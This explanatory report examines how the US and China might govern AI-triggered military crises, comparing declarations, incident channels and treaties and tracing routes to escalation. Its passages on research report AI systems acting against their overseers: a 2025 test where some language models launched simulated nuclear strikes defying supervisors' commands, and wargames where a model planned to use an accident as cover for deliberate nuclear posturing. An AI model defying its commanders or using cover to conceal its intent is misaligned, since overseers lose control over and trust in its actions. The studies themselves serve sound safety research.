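# Governing AI in Military Crises: Joint Declarations, Communication Channels and Binding Treaties

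## What counts as an AI-powered military crisis, and which instruments address it

An AI-powered military crisis is a confrontation between states that begins when a military system containing artificial intelligence (AI) fails or is used. The United States and China came close to one in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) recounts that officials discovered the report was wrong shortly before the planned operation. An analyst had used an AI chatbot to assess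 the cargo, which the chatbot misidentified.

One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war." CNN based its story on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was actually carrying, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

To prevent such crises or limit the damage, governments can issue joint declarations, exchange information, agree on how their forces behave when they meet, set up hotlines or sign treaties. Most of these instruments date from the Cold War. Applying them to AI requires some agreement on what the danger is.

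### The four phases

One attempt at such an agreement comes from a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between unofficial experts of rival countries. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held this one since 2019. An American participant, Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

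- Initiation: a technical failure occurs, or a government decides to use an AI system in a way that is provocative or dangerous, knowingly or not.
- Action: the AI-enabled system does something that other states can observe.
- Effect: the action harms civilians, infrastructure, military forces or the natural environment.
- Response: the harmed state limits the damage at home, engages the military it holds responsible, or retaliates.

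If the response also relies on AI-enabled systems, each of them could cause a new failure or provocation, and the cycle can start again. The case of the Chinese ship ended after initiation but before action. It also only partly fits the model, because Sisson describes actions by AI-enabled platforms, whereas here sailors would have boarded a ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

One of Sisson's three kinds of technical failure is the identifiable error, an ordinary fault that people can find and trace. The chatbot's misreading of the cargo is probably one. A common cause is overfitting. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from the Belfer Center, describes this as a model fitting its training data too closely and then giving incongruous answers when real conditions differ.

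An unidentifiable error is one that nobody can trace, either because the model is a "black box" or because the AI itself is malicious. For example, a missile defense system might ignore an incoming missile for reasons its engineers cannot reconstruct. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points to three properties of modern systems that make diagnosis harder: their decision processes are difficult to interpret, their behavior shifts with new inputs, and their performance can degrade after deployment.

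Unintentional signal distortion has natural causes, including events in space. A solar storm, for example, might corrupt satellite data and cause software that is working as designed to report a launch that never happened.

Government uses fall into four kinds, depending on whether the government intended the act and whether the act disrupts a function or destroys it. The examples are hypothetical:

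- Intentional disruption: a navy feeds false signals to a rival's surveillance software, a technique called spoofing.
- Intentional destruction: a commander sends a swarm of drones to knock out a radar station.
- Accidental or unauthorized disruption: an AI system built for espionage interferes with a nuclear command network that nobody told it to enter.
- Accidental or unauthorized destruction: an armed patrol drone fires on a coast guard vessel without orders.

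The state affected by an incident sees the action and its effect but has to guess how it began, so a malfunction may look the same as an attack. American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

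The American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue includes this uncertainty in its definition of a crisis that is "out of control." In Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the phrase covers a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. A crisis can also meet the definition while every machine works properly, if governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate.

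Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, objects that crises rarely stem from a machine failure or one government's decision alone, and more often arise because several parties misread each other. Sisson accepts that the model leaves out much of the politics, and says its purpose is to structure discussion, not to prove or predict anything. That seems a fair defense as long as nobody treats the list of initiators as a full account of why crises happen.

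### Deciding what to govern first

Sisson separates governance, which makes a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which reduces the harm if one occurs. Governance would include a ban on using AI to interfere with nuclear command systems, while preparedness would include an agreed procedure for telling the other side that a drone has malfunctioned. Preparedness has a practical advantage when the cause of an error can't be identified, because a government can warn its rival about a malfunctioning drone before anyone knows what went wrong.

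Two governments cannot regulate every system at once, so they need to set priorities. Sisson offers three methods. The first is to rank systems by risk, which is the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. The second is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis. The third is to start with the systems closest to deployment.

The methods can give quite different answers. All the numbers in this table are invented:

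| System | Chance of starting a crisis in a year | Seriousness (points) | Risk (chance × seriousness) | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that analyzes nuclear warning data | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Armed patrol drones | 5% | 100 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Chatbot for intelligence analysts | 20% | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0 (in use) |

The warning software poses the greatest risk, followed by the drones and then the chatbot. The drones appear in the most scenarios, followed by the chatbot and then the warning software. The chatbot is closest to deployment, followed by the drones and then the warning software.

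The risk ranking is also sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. If the true chance for the warning software is 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, its risk falls from 10 to 1, and it drops from first place to last. Experience could hardly settle which figure is right, because showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 0.1% would require roughly 3,000 years of operation without a crisis, or 3,000 independent copies of the system running for one year without one. The software and its surroundings would also have to stay the same throughout, but military AI changes over time.

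This is why nobody can yet estimate how likely these crises are. Sisson finds no widely accepted method for doing so, even for broad categories of crisis, and Sun adds that there are too few data on real AI failures in military settings. Secrecy makes estimation harder still. The public learned about the Chinese ship only because people talked to reporters. Simulations and experiments on escalation can show how a crisis might unfold, but not how often one will begin.

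The other two methods avoid the probability problem but have their own weaknesses. When counting scenarios, analysts cannot foresee every one, and the total depends on how finely they divide them. A drone collision could be one scenario or five, depending on whether they distinguish between types of ship. To judge nearness to deployment, analysts rely on forecasts of product development, and they can miss an immature technology that suddenly comes into use.

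Sisson sees no basis for trusting one method over the others, and allows states to combine them or give extra weight to civilian harm. Sun prefers a hybrid, in which governments start with mature systems and keep watching emerging ones. The hybrid looks most workable, since a government at least knows what its own forces are about to deploy. It still needs some judgment about seriousness, because ranking by maturity alone would always put a chatbot ahead of a nuclear warning system. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, suggests that agreeing on a hierarchy could itself be one of the first steps between the two countries.

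### The instruments and their legal force

Colin Kahl, another American participant in the dialogue, responded to Sisson with a list of measures the two governments could explore. Other proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The table lists the main types of instrument.

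| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Commits governments politically, but not legally | The US and Chinese presidents' 2024 statement on human control over nuclear use |
| Confidence-building measure | Makes a rival's actions easier to read, usually on a voluntary basis | Advance notice of exercises with drone swarms (proposed by Kahl) |
| Encounter rules | Set conduct for rival ships, aircraft and drones that meet | A person must authorize any use of weapons during an air intercept (proposed by Kahl) |
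| Hotline or incident channel | Gives governments or militaries a direct link, for crises in general or for one defined kind of event | A line for incidents involving autonomous AI (proposed) |
| Binding treaty | Creates obligations under international law | A treaty on autonomous weapons (under discussion at the United Nations) |

"Declaration" and "treaty" describe the legal form of a text. The other three rows describe what the parties do, and any of them can be based on either a declaration or a treaty.

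The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. The test is whether the wording and circumstances show that the parties undertook legal obligations. Treaties tend to use "shall" for what the parties must do and usually contain clauses on entry into force and withdrawal, while political texts more often use verbs such as "intend," "affirm" or "stress."

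Two rulings of the International Court of Justice show that a document's label matters little to whether it is binding. In 1978 the court held that a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement, but that the one issued by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey did not commit the two countries to take their dispute to the court. In 1994 it found that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain, were a binding agreement because they recorded commitments that the two governments had accepted. The court reached this finding even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a legal agreement.

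A state that breaks a treaty violates international law, and the injured party can demand that it stop and repair the damage. The treaty also continues to bind the state after a change of government. A state that abandons a political commitment may lose trust and standing but breaks no law. No police force enforces either kind of commitment, and treaties can expire. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

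An instrument's legal force is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in 1963 through a binding agreement, although it was titled a "memorandum of understanding" and dealt with telecommunications equipment. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons but was not legally binding. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that the presidents "stressed the need" for human control, wording that sets no procedure or deadline. In an emergency, leaders could use the hotline, while the statement would give them a shared expectation about how the other side makes its decisions.

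States face the same choice of form for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Belfer Center reports that a group of government experts at the United Nations considered four ways to put its principles into practice. States could write a new legal instrument, issue a non-binding declaration, adapt existing law, or affirm that existing law is enough.

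### Human in, on and out of the loop

Many of these texts promise "human control," and three terms describe how much of it a system allows. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene.

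In July 2026, a Russian drone struck Zaporizhzhia with no human in the loop. Its onboard software selected propane tanks at a gas station as the target, but the drone missed them and killed three people sheltering nearby, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026). Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so no operator could have called the drone back.

Other cases are harder to classify. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut also used AI to identify targets within a selected area. People decided where such drones would attack but software selected the targets,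 so a promise of human control means little unless it specifies which of those decisions it covers.

Sun argues that the right form of human oversight depends on the task. Nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attack need a human in or on the loop, while some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually operate without one. Sun also warns that the human role is often a formality, with little real opportunity to intervene. The Brookings glossary's standard of "meaningful human control" is stricter. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. It also requires that both the weapon's design and the operators' training let them control it effectively.

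Diplomatic texts have mostly left these questions open. Su and colleagues found that governments' work on AI and nuclear weapons focuses on keeping a human in the loop but doesn't settle what "human control and involvement" requires. A common definition is harder to agree on because nuclear-armed states authorize the use of their weapons in different ways and disclose the details unevenly. Operators can also trust a machine too much or too little. In the case of the Chinese ship, the people between the chatbot and any use of force caught the mistake, but only after the military had begun preparing to act on it.

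## How AI can start a crisis or speed its escalation

An AI system can raise a false alarm, act without authorization, react to a rival's automated system, or leave leaders less time to decide. People can also use AI to forge messages. If an AI system breaks into another country's networks, the victim may not know whether a government ordered it. Most of these routes to a crisis have precedents that did not involve AI, and researchers have studied several in experiments.

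### False alarms and misidentification

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, knew the system was new, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

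Unfamiliar conditions can cause similar errors in AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a hypothetical targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Whether such an error causes a crisis depends partly on whether the people in charge doubt the system's output, as Petrov did.

Human operators don't always catch an automated system's errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot missile system's automated identification made errors that contributed to three deaths. Crews habitually deferred to the automatic settings. Distrusting a system that is right can also be deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn,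 Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is unjustified rejection of its advice. To study both, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge within a few seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

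When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer. That chance peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust it more than having none. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

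Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the civilians followed wrong AI advice 9% of the time.

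Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to take advice from anyone. Mistakes had no real consequences for either group.

### Unauthorized actions and machines that react to each other

An autonomous system can work as programmed and still do something no commander wanted. For example, a border patrol system might classify warning shots as an attack and return fire.

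A system may also disregard its instructions. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a 2025 test of 12 language models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, so the result is more relevant to drones and software agents that take orders in ordinary language.

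If both sides automate their responses, their systems can escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which rival drone fleets have fixed "red lines," and each violation triggers a response that crosses the next line, until there is a global war. Something similar has happened in commerce. In 2011, one Amazon bookseller's program kept setting its price for a biology book at 0.998 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's program kept setting its own at 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million.

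Neither program malfunctioned, and either would have been harmless alone. Two patrol systems could escalate the same way, possibly within seconds, if each answered the other's moves with slightly more force. A military can't find this problem just by testing its own system, because the outcome also depends on the rival's rules, which are usually secret.

### Less time to decide

Kahn and colleagues report that in the war with Iran, the US military used an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven to bring senior commanders information within minutes, which used to take hours or days. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that military AI raises the risk of inadvertent or premature escalation if it leaves people less time to make decisions in a crisis.

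If software finishes its analysis an hour sooner, leaders can spend that hour checking it rather than deciding sooner. They are less likely to do so if they think the other side is about to attack, and they have more reason to think so if that side uses AI. Time pressure may also make people rely more on the software. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which had tighter time limits and more obscured aircraft.

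### Forged messages and unexplained intrusions

In November 2008, two days after terrorists attacked Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the following month that the country had put its air force on high alert. AI can now imitate a particular leader's voice or face, which makes such a hoax easier and gives officials a reason to doubt genuine messages too. Hotlines can include ways to authenticate the sender, but they don't protect against a fake video that spreads among the public.

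Cyber intrusions are hard to attribute even without AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers. American officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and an Israeli accomplice.

When a government orders an operation that uses AI agents, an agent could cause a crisis by doing something nobody ordered. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign, with people choosing the targets and approving key steps. If an AI agent in such a campaign strayed into a nuclear command network, the attacker's records of the agent's instructions might show that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but a government would be reluctant to give those records to a rival.

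### Language models in simulated crises

Militaries are starting to use language models for analysis and advice, so researchers have tested how these models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

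Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the game's rules escalated. Payne gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made it more severe than intended, and only the side that took the action would know. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and models sometimes planned to exploit them. One reasoned that its earlier accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing." A real government could be tempted to do the same, which is one reason a rival might not believe a claim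 that a machine had malfunctioned.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models to questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, while threats made up 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

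The two results are closer than they look, because one is a percentage of games and the other is a percentage of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. For 95% of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%.

The design of the game probably explains much of the remaining gap. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, with no opponent to respond. In Payne's games, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won.

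League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also suspect that a game's rules contribute to escalation. In their games, two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players began using nuclear weapons only when that side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games of each kind. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson don't know which difference from Payne's set-up mattered.

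Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Both explanations could be true. A model might have learned to treat escalation as a way to win, but escalate only when there is something to win.

The advice is also inconsistent, though an official who asks only once and in one language would not notice. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.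 Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same nuclear decision in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

Earlier studies had found that language models tend to escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models as decision-makers for invented nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in the description of the scenario.

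As Panda and Reddie point out, games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would decide whether to start a nuclear war. A defense ministry could use these games to reject a model that gives erratic advice or becomes aggressive under a deadline. But the games don't show whether officials would follow the advice, and they leave out much of what leaders do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, sending private signals or asking for more information. Running more games measures the model's behavior more precisely but doesn't make it a better stand-in for a government. The results also can't be checked against a real case, because nuclear powers have never fought a war with each other using nuclear weapons.

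### When nobody is on board

Wargames with human players provide more direct evidence about people, although the players risk nothing and tend to be biased toward action, as League and Dawson note. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through a crisis in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players escalated less after losing a drone, and a separate survey experiment supported the finding. Losing a machine causes less anger than losing a crew and puts leaders under less pressure to retaliate.

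Two real cases fit this pattern. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump prepared air strikes on Iran but called them off, saying the expected deaths were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone." An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a nearby American aircraft with 35 people on board but chose not to. Six months later, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, the United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it held responsible. Within days it also killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The contractor's death was one reason for that escalation, though there were others.

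The second case took place over the Black Sea in March 2023. According to the US military, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone, one of them hit its propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that its fighters had touched the drone. The United States released video and continued its surveillance flights, but did not retaliate with force. The two countries' defense ministers spoke by phone the next day.

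Uncrewed aircraft can therefore make restraint easier, which is an argument against treating every new drone as a step toward war. But they may also make incidents more frequent, because a government will send a drone where it would not risk a pilot, and a rival will be quicker to shoot it down, as Iran's choice of target in 2019 suggests. Restraint may also depend on the drone being the target rather than the attacker. When a drone kills people, the injured side has little reason to hold back just because nobody was on board.

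Humans remotely piloted the drones in 2019 and 2023, so neither case shows how a government would respond to the actions of an autonomous drone. The best available evidence comes from Ukraine. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) notes that autonomous weapons there did not appear to provoke more retaliation than remotely piloted drones. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war and striking each other regularly. Two countries at peace might react differently to a first attack by an autonomous weapon.

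### Which instruments could interrupt each route

The table pairs each route with the instruments that could interrupt it.

| Route | Instrument that could interrupt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm or misidentification | Advance notice of launches and exercises; a hotline to ask about a warning | The government must doubt the warning enough to ask, and believe the answer |
| Unauthorized action | An incident channel to report a malfunction; a treaty restricting the weapon | The report may look like an excuse for a deliberate attack |
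| Two automated systems reacting to each other | Encounter rules that set distances and require a person to approve fire | The rules have to be in the software or orders before the systems meet |
| Less time to decide | A declaration or treaty requiring human control over certain decisions | A person can be in control and still have only minutes |
| Forged messages | A hotline that authenticates the sender | It does not stop fakes aimed at the public |
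| Intrusion of uncertain origin | An incident channel; a declaration or treaty putting nuclear command networks off limits | Explaining the intrusion means admitting to espionage |

Shoker and colleagues argue that if a government has already told its rival about a known flaw in a system, the rival has more reason to believe a later claim that the flaw caused an incident. But the disclosure also reveals a weakness that the rival could exploit.

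Communication cannot prevent every escalation, even between countries that trust each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the dialogue and incident channel proposed by the United States would not restrict the AI that either country develops. They could help leaders interpret a drone attack after it happens, but two automated systems could exchange fire before anyone used the channel. Preventing that exchange would require limits on what the systems can do without human approval.

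## Joint declarations by leaders and governments

The quickest way for governments to set limits on military AI is to announce them. Presidents can make a joint declaration at a single meeting, without parliamentary approval. Since 2022, governments have issued a series of declarations on human control of military AI, and the subject has come up at three meetings between American and Chinese presidents.

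The two countries did not sign a common text at any of the three meetings. Each government published its own summary, called a readout. They have agreed on no more than what both readouts contain, so small differences in wording matter.

### How a promise without legal force can change conduct

If Washington and Beijing have both said that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, planners on each side have less reason to fear that the other's computers will launch missiles by mistake. Officials who object to an automated system in their own defense ministry can quote their president. A government that openly breaks its word will find it harder to reach another agreement.

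People can cite a non-binding text when a government violates it, as they did with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union, signed the act, which contained promises on human rights. The next year, Soviet dissidents founded a group to report violations, and Western governments raised such cases at later conferences. The act did not protect the dissidents, and the Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled many of the group's members.

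A closer precedent is the 2015 announcement by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by groups it linked to China had dropped steeply. However, the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The promise may have reinforced a change already under way, but it did not make that change last.

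It was also easier to verify than a promise about human control. Companies can find traces of a break-in on their own computers, so outsiders could tell roughly whether China was keeping its word. There are no such traces to show whether a person or a program made a decision inside a command center, so a government could break a promise of human control without facing political consequences.

Very general promises are hard to break. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence in January 2022. Less than two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin publicly ordered a higher state of nuclear readiness. Many governments condemned the order, but none could point to a rule in the January statement that it violated.

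Declarations usually lack definitions, a way to check compliance and a procedure for disputes. If American intelligence learned that China had automated its assessment of missile warnings, American officials could not say whether this broke a promise of human control, because nobody has defined "human control". They would have no right to inspect the system, and China would have no duty to discuss it. New START, by contrast, gave the United States and Russia a commission in which to raise complaints.

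Undefined terms can hide a disagreement from the public and even from the negotiators. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to build a relationship of "strategic stability," but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two governments define the phrase differently. Their accounts of the economic results also differed, with the White House listing rare earths as a concern and China's main diplomatic readout not naming them.

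### Lima, November 2024

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, said that Washington would welcome a Chinese and Russian commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. China made that commitment six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the American readout, which Lonergan quotes, the two countries agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Chinese government also described this as a shared position. The Lima statement is the firmest of the three US–China statements because each government attributed the commitment to both leaders.

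The Lima statement is the narrowest of the joint declarations because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps that lead to it. Before the president decides, satellites and radars detect something, software classifies it, officers judge whether the warning is real, and advisers present a set of options. After the decision, crews carry out the order.

The false alarm of 1983 shows why those steps matter. Stanislav Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons; his job was to assess warnings and pass them on. A government could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still meet the wording of the Lima commitment, provided a leader made the final choice. In another false alarm, that leader could then act on a warning that nobody had questioned.

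The wording also does not restrict the use of AI in targeting and planning. Software could choose which missile sites to strike, match weapons to them and draft the options from which the president would select. The wording does not cover conventional attacks either, including those that might destroy some of a rival's nuclear forces.

Another difficulty is that people can make a decision long before anyone carries it out. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an American first strike killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, its designers considered a fully automatic version. In the version they deployed, the leadership could activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions and broken communications, a small crew in a bunker would send the launch order. A government could argue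 that the leaders had made the decision when they switched the system on. By that reasoning, even the automatic version would have been under human control. A better-worded commitment would require a person to decide after the warning arrives.

The Lima understanding showed that the two governments could agree on something in this field while competing in almost everything else. In the Brookings–Tsinghua exchange that Sisson opened, Xiao Qian calls it a valuable precedent because it concerned a matter of existential importance. But The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little further cooperation followed until the Beijing summit in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

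The commitment may not last, either. It came from an American president with two months left in office, and a successor can drop it without breaking any law. In December 2024, Congress adopted a firmer measure in the annual defense act, making it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. That policy covers only American forces, but unlike the readout, it remains in statute when the president changes.

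### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. Lonergan recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng beforehand in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue that would include notice of AI-related security incidents. After the visit, both governments announced such a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

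In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control." Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) gives the remark as saying that the two sides "should maintain human control over AI technologies." Both accounts report what Xi thought the two countries should do. According to Xinhua, Trump replied that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation, but the report mentions no promise from him about human control.

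The White House published the American account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House's lines on AI next to those of China's State Council. The table draws on both and takes Xi's remark from the foreign ministry's readout.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
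|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control | Absent from the quoted lines on AI | Xi's statement that AI must stay under it |

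Most of these differences are small, but the term "super intelligence" (SI) could cause trouble. It is the Trump administration's term for AI and does not imply a system beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use it. But the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its published version. After an incident with a simple targeting program, a government that wanted to avoid a conversation could say that the program was not super intelligence.

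Lonergan likens the line about human control to the Lima statement. The two are similar, but the Lima statement recorded an agreement between two leaders about one decision, whereas the Washington line was one leader's remark about an entire technology. Keeping AI "under human control" could mean that a person approves each action, that someone can switch a system off, or that humanity does not lose control of very capable AI. Xi's next sentence was about developing AI for good, which suggests that weapons were not the main subject.

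The Chinese government had also made this point in a 2021 position paper, where it called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Lonergan cites the paper's warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. She adds that Beijing sees AI's dangers partly as threats to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. For a Chinese official, human control may therefore include control by the party, which an American negotiator would not have in mind.

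### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that a person should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes." He said they had also agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," which he then rephrased as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

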